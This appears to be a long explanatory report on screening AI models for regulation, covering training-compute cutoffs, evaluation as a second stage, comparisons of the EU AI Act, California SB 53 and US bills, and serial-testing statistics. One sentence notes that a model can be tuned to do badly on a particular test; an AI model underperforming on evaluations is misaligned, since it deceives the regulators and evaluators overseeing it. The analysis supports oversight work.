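# Two-stage screening of AI models: a training-compute cutoff followed by evaluation

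## Training compute, cutoffs and screening tests

In a two-stage screen for AI models, a regulator first flags every model whose training used more than a fixed amount of computation. Evaluators then test what the flagged models can do and what harm they could help to cause, and the results determine what the developer must do next. Hospitals and airports have screened people in a similar way for decades, giving everyone a quick, cheap test and only those who fail it a slow, expensive one. For AI models, the first stage already exists in law. The European Union sets the cutoff at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set it at 10^26, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026).

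### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The model consists largely of numerical values called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, computers run data through the model and adjust the parameters a little at a time. This mostly involves multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part, called floating-point numbers, so training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

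The similar abbreviation FLOP/s refers to a chip's speed, the number of operations it can perform each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, a chip's FLOP/s rating is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

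That example already contains one way to estimate training compute: multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the running time, then allow for the fact that chips in real use fall well short of their rated speed. The other way needs no knowledge of the hardware. It starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data, which developers count in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). As a rule of thumb,

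training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training. Producing a prediction takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists the same figure. The rule is rough, and for models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

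There is no agreed standard for what counts toward a model's training compute. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers train the model further on selected examples or by rewarding good answers. Heim and Koessler would exclude this later work, known as post-training. They argue that research on how performance grows with compute concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that other firms fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be impractical. A recital in the EU's AI Act instead includes all the compute a developer uses to improve the model before deployment. This wider count now looks safer, because developers have moved much more of their computation into post-training and the 1% figure is out of date. The choice hardly matters for a model far from the cutoff, but it can determine whether anyone evaluates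 a model just below it.

### How large 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are

The two legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, differ by a factor of ten. At full rated speed, 10,000 A100 chips would take a little over five weeks to reach the lower threshold and about a year to reach the higher one. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation would cost roughly $7 million and $70 million, respectively. They call their assumed rental price for chips optimistic, and their estimates exclude staff and all the experiments that precede a final run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10^27 FLOP with a standard laptop running for 30 million years, which makes 10^25 about 300,000 years.

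Large data centres have made these quantities of compute much easier to reach. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Lee (2025) calculated that by December 2025 the largest data centre could have repeated that run more than 20 times in a month. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about a week.

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model it judged to be above 10^26 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 and which used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. An undated Epoch AI summary lists its successor, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020.

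A frontier model can now fall on either side of the 10^26 FLOP cutoff, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less, and that they included models that had pushed the frontier of capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure reportedly includes post-training. His statement allows for exceptions, and a commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

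### Why regulators chose this quantity

Regulators want to know how much harm a model could do, but they cannot measure this directly. The case for using training compute instead rests on a chain of correlations. Researchers have found that a model's loss, the size of its prediction errors, falls predictably as training compute increases along with data and parameters. They call these relationships scaling laws. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models are usually more dangerous if misused and have more users who depend on them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that all of these correlations are loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

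The link between a model's errors and its abilities is particularly uneven. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that, during GPT-3's development, early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and then performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article responds that all-or-nothing performance is often what matters, because a sum is either right or wrong. On either view, compute gives a regulator a fair idea of a model's general level but a poor idea of which specific abilities it has.

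Because the connection is so loose, compute is attractive mainly for its practical advantages, and the biggest is timing. A developer has to decide the size of the model and the amount of data before a large run begins, if only to budget for it, and can therefore calculate the training compute in advance. Capabilities can't be evaluated until there is a model to test, and the number of users, another candidate measure, is unknown until after release. A regulator can require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model, only if the cutoff is based on a quantity known before training.

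Compute is also easy to measure. The calculation for Llama above took one line, whereas a serious evaluation takes skilled people and access to the model. Compute is also hard to game, at least in the short run. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test, but with a given training method, cutting compute means accepting a weaker model. Over time, better methods get more out of each operation. Because compute is expensive, a high cutoff spares universities and small firms from evaluation.

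Outsiders can also check training compute, though how well depends on what they can see. Heim and Koessler point to the companies that rent out data-centre capacity, which can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning anything about the model's design or data. Where a developer has published too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025 it counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently place on either side of that line. Public information is therefore not enough, and a compute cutoff needs a duty to report or the cooperation of the data centres.

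### A filter first, an evaluation second

Among critics of using compute in regulation, Heim and Koessler single out Sara Hooker, who in 2024 questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that any fixed cutoff may soon be obsolete. They partly agree, but argue that the objection depends on what the cutoff is for. In their view, compute is too crude a proxy to determine which safety measures a developer must take. They propose using the cutoff only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Model evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what the developer has to do.

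The proposal rests on the principle that a cruder measure should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. Having to notify the authorities and pay for an evaluation is a tolerable burden even for a developer whose model turns out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler allow some precautions to start at the cutoff, provided that the developer can drop them if the evaluation shows they are unnecessary. They find the same pattern outside AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and does a thorough study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess systemic risks.

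Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, carry the division of labour one step further and distinguish three kinds of threshold:

- A compute threshold is a limit on training compute. It is easy to measure but far removed from harm, so they too would use it only as an initial filter.
- A capability threshold describes something a model can do, for example give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. They treat it as the main trigger for additional safety measures.
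- A risk threshold states how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. American aviation rules have one: a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

In principle, decisions should be based on risk thresholds, because people care about harm. But estimates of the risk from AI are still too unreliable for this, so Koessler and colleagues would mainly use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds. In a two-stage screen, the compute cutoff is the first test, and the second relies mostly on capability thresholds.

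### The vocabulary of screening

How well this arrangement works depends on how often the first test errs, and in which direction. Medicine has exact terms for describing these errors, all defined relative to a target condition, the property the screen is meant to find. This might be a tumour in a patient or, in an AI model, a capability that could enable large-scale harm.

In this invented example, a regulator screens 1,000 models, 20 of which have the target condition. The compute cutoff sorts them as follows.

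| | Has the target condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff (flagged) | 16 | 49 (false positives) | 65 |
| Below the cutoff (passed) | 4 (false negatives) | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all models that are dangerous, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that are above the cutoff, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless models that are below the cutoff, here 931 of 980, or 95%. A false positive is a harmless model above the cutoff, and a false negative, or miss, is a dangerous model below it.

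Only 16 of the 65 flagged models, about a quarter, have the condition, even though both percentages sound respectable. Because prevalence is low, 5% of the harmless models outnumber all the dangerous ones. A regulator who imposed heavy duties on all 65 would be wrong about three-quarters of them. This is the statistical part of the case for a second stage, which can clear the 49 harmless models. The second stage can't correct the other error, because nobody evaluates the four dangerous models below the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff would catch more of these, but it would also produce more false positives and require more evaluations.

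### From training run to decision

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training will take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a cutoff of 10^25, the developer knows before training starts that the regulator will flag the model. It notifies the regulator and takes whatever precautions apply during the run, such as guarding the model against theft. After the run, the developer reports the actual count. Evaluators then test the finished model for the target condition and compare the results with capability thresholds set beforehand. If the model stays below them, the developer may release it and drop precautions that have proved unnecessary. If it crosses one, the developer has to wait until adequate safeguards are in place before releasing it. Under a cutoff of 10^26, the same model falls well below the cutoff, and the developer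 releases it without a second-stage evaluation.

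## Deciding what the screen should find and what a flag should trigger

The developer in that last case either got a dangerous model past the regulator or skipped a pointless evaluation, depending on what the regulator wanted to find. Heim and Koessler list five questions for anyone regulating general-purpose models: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric to use to pick out those models, what value of the metric to set as the cutoff, and what to require of models above it. The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26 concerns only the fourth question, the cutoff value. A designer needs to settle the target condition and the consequence of a flag before choosing that value, because the right value depends on both.

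### Three candidates for the target condition

A regulator can screen for a specific dangerous capability, such as hacking. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, a model reaches the "High" level for hacking if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Evaluators can test a finished model for this capability without knowing who will use it.

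Alternatively, the regulator can look for the most capable models, whatever they are good at. Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This way, nobody has to name the danger beforehand. Heim and Koessler note that models beyond the current frontier may have dangerous capabilities that are hard to predict, and that testing for a list of capabilities can give a false sense of having covered everything. But the condition is relative, so a model can stop meeting it when a competitor releases something better.

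The third candidate is expected harm, the damage a model could cause weighted by its probability. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 takes this approach to cyber attacks, with a threshold of "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the companies' wording and concluded that the same model could meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. For each type of attack, they calculate

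expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success,

once with the AI model and once without it. The difference is the harm the model adds. It also depends on how the developer releases the model, so they multiply by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers and less than 1 if access is restricted. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters), since anyone can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

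A hypothetical model shows how far the three conditions can diverge. Suppose that without it, criminals make 10,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, for a total of $1 billion. With the model open to the public, they would make 15,000 attacks and 4% would succeed, for a total of $3 billion. The model therefore adds $2 billion of harm a year at an exposure factor of 1. At launch the developer admits only vetted customers, which lowers the factor to 0.1 and the added harm to $200 million, below the regulator's limit of $1 billion. Two years later, when a dozen better models are on the market, the developer publishes the weights. The factor rises to 2 and the added harm to $4 billion, if nothing else about the attacks has changed.

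| Target condition | At launch, vetted customers only | Two years later, weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Can automate attacks on defended targets | Yes | Yes |
| Is among the most capable models | Yes | No |
| Adds more than $1 billion of expected harm a year | No | Yes |

The model and its training compute are the same in both columns, which is a reason to prefer the condition in the first row. A compute count made at the end of training can't reflect a competitor's progress or a later decision to publish the weights.

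Estimates of expected harm are still poor. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber values as illustrative and base them on an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to derive a threshold for biological weapons. This favours using a named capability as the target condition, with harm estimates in a supporting role, as Koessler and colleagues proposed. The list of capabilities will need regular additions. Each capability is a separate target condition, so a cutoff might catch nearly every model that can hack but miss most of those that can help to design a pathogen.

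Legislators have tended to mix the candidate targets. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by harm, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But the state's Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definition of "frontier model" each year, is supposed to keep that definition on models at the frontier. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The department could therefore follow its instructions and still recommend a cutoff that excludes models of the kind the law was written to guard against.

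The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, is more consistent. It requires the responsible official to set the thresholds to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and no others. Oddly, it allows the official only to raise the thresholds.

### Why sensitivity depends on this choice

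The denominator of sensitivity is the number of models that have the target condition, so sensitivity can't be calculated until the designer has chosen that condition. The earlier example had 1,000 models, of which 65 were above the compute cutoff. The numbers below, also invented, show how the same cutoff performs for each candidate condition.

| Target condition | Models that have it | Of these, above the cutoff | Sensitivity |
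|---|---|---|---|
| Can automate attacks on defended targets | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Is among the ten most capable models | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Adds more than $1 billion of expected harm a year | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The cutoff and the models are unchanged, and the same 65 developers receive a letter. The screen misses four of the eight models in the bottom row because they are fairly small and their developers published the weights.

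No one can check a claim that a cutoff of 10^26 FLOP "catches the dangerous models" until the person making it defines "dangerous." The definition in the middle row makes the cutoff look good, since the most capable models have usually taken the most compute to train. That pattern is less dependable now that Anthropic has released frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

### What happens above the cutoff in existing laws and drafts

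The other choice is what a developer must do once its model exceeds the compute cutoff. A *screening cutoff* triggers only a second-stage evaluation, while an *obligation cutoff* sets the developer's duties by itself. One way to tell which kind a law uses is to check whether it requires an evaluation before the heavier duties apply.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, only required companies to give the government information. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report current or planned training, how they protected the model's weights, the results of their red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what they had done about those results. Heim and Koessler point out that the order did not require companies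 to secure the weights or do the red-teaming. The order therefore had no heavier duties that could be made to depend on an evaluation.

The EU's AI Act does much more at a lower number. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. Article 52 gives the provider, the Act's term for the developer, two weeks to notify the European Commission. Article 55 then requires it to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties arrive together, so the evaluation is one of them and does not decide whether the others apply. The provider can try to rebut the presumption under Article 52(2), and the duties fall away if it succeeds. (The Commission can also designate models below the cutoff.)

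SB 53 has two tiers. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

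Revenue therefore determines whether a Californian developer has the lighter or the heavier duties. Under the framework, the developer sets its own capability thresholds, tests against them and chooses safeguards based on the results, but the law does not require it to use outside evaluators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, reports that legislators added mandatory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. New York dropped a similar requirement from its RAISE Act, while Illinois has made outside evaluation mandatory in SB 315.

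The July version of the FRONTIER Act also sorts developers by size. A developer that crosses 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, says these duties start on the day the developer crosses that threshold. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and has revenue above $50 million, needs a safety framework and an annual audit of its compliance with that framework. Once spending reaches $10 billion and revenue exceeds $5 billion, a licensed outside organisation judges whether the developer's safety practices are good enough. The forum post puts about five companies in that top tier. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend any model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Unlike the routine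 duties, that power depends on a judgement about the particular model.

A draft bill Anthropic took to Congress in the autumn comes closer to a screen. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes independent evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department, examine developers and their models periodically, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on roughly SB 53's scale. The draft's cutoff is 10^25 FLOP, according to a post by Trump adviser David Sacks reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

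| Instrument | Compute cutoff (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Does an evaluation come before the heavier duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Reporting to the government | No heavier duties |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, mitigation, security and incident reports | No, but the provider can seek release from them |
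| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publication and incident reports | No, revenue decides |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Publication and incident reports | No, revenue and spending decide |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | 10^25 | Periodic outside evaluation | Yes, before the government blocks a model |

Congress now has stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use, and would let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Under both proposals, the decision on a model comes after an examination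 of that model, as it should in a two-stage screen.

### Are the executive order and the EU Act really filters?

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that both instruments use compute mostly as an initial filter. The executive order was like an initial filter in that it imposed a light burden, but it had no next stage to pass models on to. A company with alarming red-teaming results owed the government the same kinds of reports as a company whose model was harmless.

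The EU Act is harder to classify. Notification and evaluation fit the claim well. Heim and Koessler admit that the duty to mitigate looks like a problem for it, but reply that the codes of practice, which spell out what Article 55 demands, can make particular safeguards depend on the evaluation's results. That seems fair, since a developer can only mitigate risks that it has found. But the provider of a harmless model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP must also maintain cybersecurity and report incidents, even though no one has found any risk. The security measures fit Heim and Koessler's scheme only as precautions that the developer can later drop.

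Their defence therefore depends on what a provider must show to be released from its duties, and so on which condition the screen is meant to find. Heim and Koessler take Article 52(2) to release any model that turns out not to pose systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes a narrower test, in which the developer has to show that its model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. Under that test, the provider of a leading model would keep all its duties even if evaluators had found the model harmless, while the provider of a model that could automate cyber attacks might shed them if the model had fallen well behind its rivals. The EU's compute threshold would then be an obligation cutoff with an exemption for less capable models, rather than the screening cutoff with some precautions attached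 that Heim and Koessler's interpretation makes it.

### The cost of being flagged

Critics of compute cutoffs would say that a flag always burdens developers, even if all it triggers is an evaluation. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. Sacks warned that Anthropic's draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups. Heim and Koessler themselves lend this view some support, since they expected the executive order's reporting duties to push companies into testing and security work simply to avoid looking irresponsible. A flag may also carry a stigma. The EU's flag includes the words "systemic risk", which a customer could easily mistake for a finding about the model.

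Much of this is an objection to obligation cutoffs. The Center for Data Innovation lists risk frameworks, audits and reporting duties as burdens, whereas under a screening cutoff the developer of a harmless model has to submit a notification and have the model evaluated. Heim and Koessler regard the pressure to test as desirable, because closer scrutiny is the purpose of the flag. The stigma depends partly on wording. A notice that a model "has been selected for evaluation because of its training compute" is not an accusation, and in the earlier example three-quarters of the flagged models were harmless.

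If a developer may not release a flagged model until evaluators have finished, a queue delays harmless models as much as dangerous ones. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the queue could grow quickly. Letting developers release a model once a deadline passes would limit the wait, but developers would then release some models that evaluators hadn't finished testing.

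## Calculating what two tests in series can detect

The length of that queue and the number of dangerous models that get past both stages depend on how common the target condition is and how often each stage errs. Introductory epidemiology courses teach this calculation as serial testing, in which only people who test positive on the first test take the second. Penn State's *Diagnostic Tests & Disease Screening Studies*, the online notes for one such course, uses the example of screening 10,000 people for diabetes, 500 of whom have it. A simple blood sugar test flags 350 of the 500 and misses 150. It also flags 1,900 people who don't have diabetes. The 2,250 people who test positive then take a glucose tolerance test, which requires fasting overnight, drinking a glucose solution and giving blood at intervals. This second test identifies 315 of the 350 diabetics and clears 1,710 of the 1,900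 others.

Together the tests find 315 of 500 diabetics, or 63%, although the first test alone finds 70% and the second finds 90% of the diabetics who take it. They wrongly diagnose only 190 of the 9,500 people without diabetes, a specificity of 98%, although the individual tests have specificities of 80% and 90%. An AI screen built the same way also has lower sensitivity and higher specificity than either of its tests alone.

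### The two formulas

Let Se1 and Sp1 be the sensitivity and specificity of the compute cutoff, and Se2 and Sp2 those of the second-stage evaluation. Suppose there are D dangerous models. The cutoff flags Se1 × D of them, and the evaluation catches a share Se2 of those, so the whole screen catches Se1 × Se2 × D. Dividing by D gives

net sensitivity = Se1 × Se2.

For harmless models it is easier to follow the mistakes. The cutoff wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp1 of them, and the evaluators then wrongly conclude that a share 1 − Sp2 of those have the target condition. A harmless model has to fail both tests before the regulator holds it back, so

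net specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2).

Se2 and Sp2 are the evaluation's sensitivity and specificity on flagged models, the only models it is used on. With that definition, the formulas are exact. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, likewise calculate the sensitivity of a sequence from the first test's sensitivity and the second test's sensitivity given the first result.

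### An invented example with 400 models

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a regulator has 400 models to screen, and 20 of them have the target condition (a prevalence of 5%). It chooses a high compute cutoff that flags half of the dangerous models (Se1 = 0.50) and passes 95% of the harmless ones (Sp1 = 0.95). Among the flagged models, the evaluation catches 80% of the dangerous ones (Se2 = 0.80) and clears 95% of the harmless ones (Sp2 = 0.95).

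| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Below the cutoff, never examined | 10 | 361 | 371 |
| Above the cutoff, evaluated | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| Evaluated and held back | 8 | about 1 | about 9 |
| Evaluated and cleared | 2 | about 18 | about 20 |

Net sensitivity is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, so the two tests together catch 8 of the 20 dangerous models. Net specificity is 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9975, so the regulator wrongly holds back about one of the 380 harmless models. Developers release the other 12 dangerous models, 10 that nobody examined and 2 that the evaluators cleared.

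### How far to trust each result

Sensitivity and specificity alone are not enough for a regulator to judge from a test result whether a model is dangerous. The positive predictive value is the share of models with a positive result that have the target condition. The negative predictive value is the share of models with a negative result that don't have it.

The positive predictive value rises from 10 of 29 (34%) after the compute cutoff to 8 of about 9 (89%) after the evaluation. If a regulator waited for the evaluation before imposing heavy duties, about one in nine of the models given those duties would be false positives, instead of about two in three.

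The negative predictive value of the cutoff is 361 of 371, or 97%. This is only about two percentage points better than passing every model without screening, which would be right for the 95% of models that are harmless.

Before any test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 20 to 380, or 1 to 19. Being above the cutoff multiplies these odds by Se1 / (1 − Sp1), which is 10. Failing the evaluation then multiplies them by Se2 / (1 − Sp2), which is 16, for final odds of 160 to 19. Being below the cutoff multiplies the original odds by (1 − Se1) / Sp1, or about 0.53. With these numbers, a flag is fairly strong evidence of danger, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence of safety.

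A model that the evaluators have cleared is more likely to be dangerous than one below the cutoff, which they never evaluate. About 10% of the cleared models have the target condition (2 of about 20), compared with 2.7% of the models below the cutoff. The rate is higher because a third of the models above the cutoff were dangerous before evaluation, and the evaluation misses one dangerous model in five. A regulator therefore has reason to monitor cleared models after release. Most of the dangerous models that the screening misses are still below the cutoff, where there are 10, compared with 2 among the cleared models.

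Predictive values also change with prevalence, even when the tests stay the same. In Penn State's example, a test with 67% sensitivity and 53% specificity has a positive predictive value of 20% when prevalence is 15%, and 38% when prevalence is 30%. If only 4 of the 400 models were dangerous and the error rates at each stage stayed the same, the positive predictive value would be about 9% after the cutoff and 62% after the evaluation.

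When a condition is very rare, even two good tests can produce mostly false alarms. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated Covid screening at a border, with 50 infected people among 100,000. A rapid test followed by a laboratory test of the positives correctly identified 32 people and wrongly identified 60. The rapid test alone would have produced about 3,000 false positives. A regulator that is unsure whether 1% or 5% of models are dangerous can still estimate net sensitivity, but should be less confident about how many of the models it holds back are dangerous.

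### The detection ceiling

Suppose the evaluators never miss a dangerous model they examine. Se2 rises to 1, and net sensitivity becomes 0.50 × 1 = 0.50. They catch all 10 dangerous models above the cutoff but none of the 10 below it, because they don't examine those. Since Se2 can't be greater than 1, net sensitivity (Se1 × Se2) can't be greater than Se1, however good the evaluation is. This limit, 10 of 20 dangerous models in the example, is the screen's detection ceiling.

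Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same problem in patients. If the first test has poor sensitivity, the people with the disease whom it misses don't get the second test, so the sequence performs badly even if the second test is very sensitive. They note that requiring two positive results cannot increase sensitivity compared with using a single test.

The ceiling limits how far the second stage that Heim and Koessler propose can make up for compute being a crude measure. The second stage's extra precision helps the 19 harmless models above the cutoff but doesn't help the regulator find the 10 dangerous ones below it. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they expect other regulation to deal with part of the problem. In the example, that regulation would have to cover half of all the dangerous models.

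Reversing the order of the tests would not raise net sensitivity either. A regulator that evaluated all 400 models first, then held back only those that failed and were also above the cutoff, would catch the same 8. Pokharel and colleagues point out that the order does not affect accuracy, and that in practice the cheaper and easier test would probably go first; the purpose of the cutoff is to save work.

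Suppose that the evaluation works equally well on models of every size. A regulator that dropped the cutoff and evaluated all 400 models would catch 16 dangerous ones instead of 8, and wrongly hold back 19 harmless ones instead of about 1. The cutoff therefore saves 371 evaluations but misses 8 more dangerous models, one for every 46 evaluations avoided. Whether the cutoff is worthwhile depends on the cost of an evaluation and the damage a missed model could do.

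Cancer screening offers a comparison with real prices. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations*, simulated the screening of five million people. Giving everyone an expensive blood test would cost $3.75 billion, while giving it only to people who failed a cheaper one would cost $714 million and find about a third fewer cancers. (Several of the authors work for SeekIn, the company behind both tests.)

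### Only false positives get a second test

In the AI example, the cutoff makes 29 mistakes, of which 19 are false positives and 10 are misses. Evaluators re-examine the 19 false positives and reduce them to about 1. They never see the 10 models the cutoff missed, and they miss 2 more, which brings the total misses to 12.

For this reason, the two tests need different strengths. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on testing for neglected tropical diseases, describes the usual arrangement, in which a highly sensitive test picks up everyone who might be infected and a highly specific one then confirms who is. False positives in the first test are acceptable because the second will remove most of them. The compute cutoff in the example has the opposite strengths, since it passes 95% of the harmless models but also half of the dangerous ones. A lower cutoff would be closer to the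 medical pattern.

Doctors who are more worried about missed cases sometimes give the second test to the people who tested negative on the first. Pokharel and colleagues mention tuberculosis, where people with suspected disease who test negative under the microscope may then get a genetic test. In their Covid simulation, the rapid test had a sensitivity of 70% and the laboratory test 90%. Retesting the positives gave a net sensitivity of 63%, and retesting the negatives gave 97%, although specificity fell from 99.9% to 95%. For the AI regulator, retesting the negatives would mean evaluating 371 models, so it would be more practical to evaluate only some of them, selected by another method.

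### Where extra effort pays

A regulator could spend money on improving either stage. Raising Se2 from 0.80 to 1.00, which would require an evaluation that misses no dangerous models, would detect 2 more of them, for a total of 10. Raising Se1 from 0.50 to 0.75 would detect 4 more, for a total of 12, without any improvement in the evaluation.

These improvements differ in size, at 20 and 25 percentage points, but improving the first stage also catches more models per percentage point. Each additional point of Se1 catches 0.01 × Se2 × 20 = 0.16 more dangerous models on average, and each additional point of Se2 catches 0.01 × Se1 × 20 = 0.10 more. The table gives the number of dangerous models caught, out of 20, for other combinations of Se1 and Se2.

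| Sensitivity of the cutoff (Se1) | Se2 = 0.60 | Se2 = 0.80 | Se2 = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 1.00 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

If the cutoff flags three-quarters of the dangerous models, a mediocre evaluation (Se2 = 0.60) catches 9 of them, more than the better evaluation catches behind the original cutoff. In general, adding a percentage point of sensitivity catches more dangerous models at whichever stage has the lower sensitivity. If the evaluators were catching only 30% of the dangerous models they saw, improving the evaluation would be the first priority.

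Raising sensitivity by a point doesn't take the same amount of work at each stage, however. Lowering the cutoff is itself easy, but it sends more harmless models to evaluation, and Se2 may fall if the evaluators have to hurry. If Se1 rose to 0.75 while Se2 dropped to 0.53, the screen would still catch 8 models but would take much more work.

### When large models are easier or harder to evaluate

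The calculation so far has used an Se2 of 0.80 among flagged models. A regulator might instead estimate Se2 by testing the evaluation on a general collection of models, most of them much smaller than the flagged ones. That estimate applies to flagged models only if the evaluation works equally well on large and small models.

Statisticians call this assumption conditional independence. It means that among models with the target condition, those above the cutoff are as likely to fail the evaluation as those below it. Ausvet's online calculator *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series* uses the same two formulas with general figures for each test, and states that the tests must be independent in this sense. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers commonly make the assumption because it simplifies the mathematics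 and because test manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.

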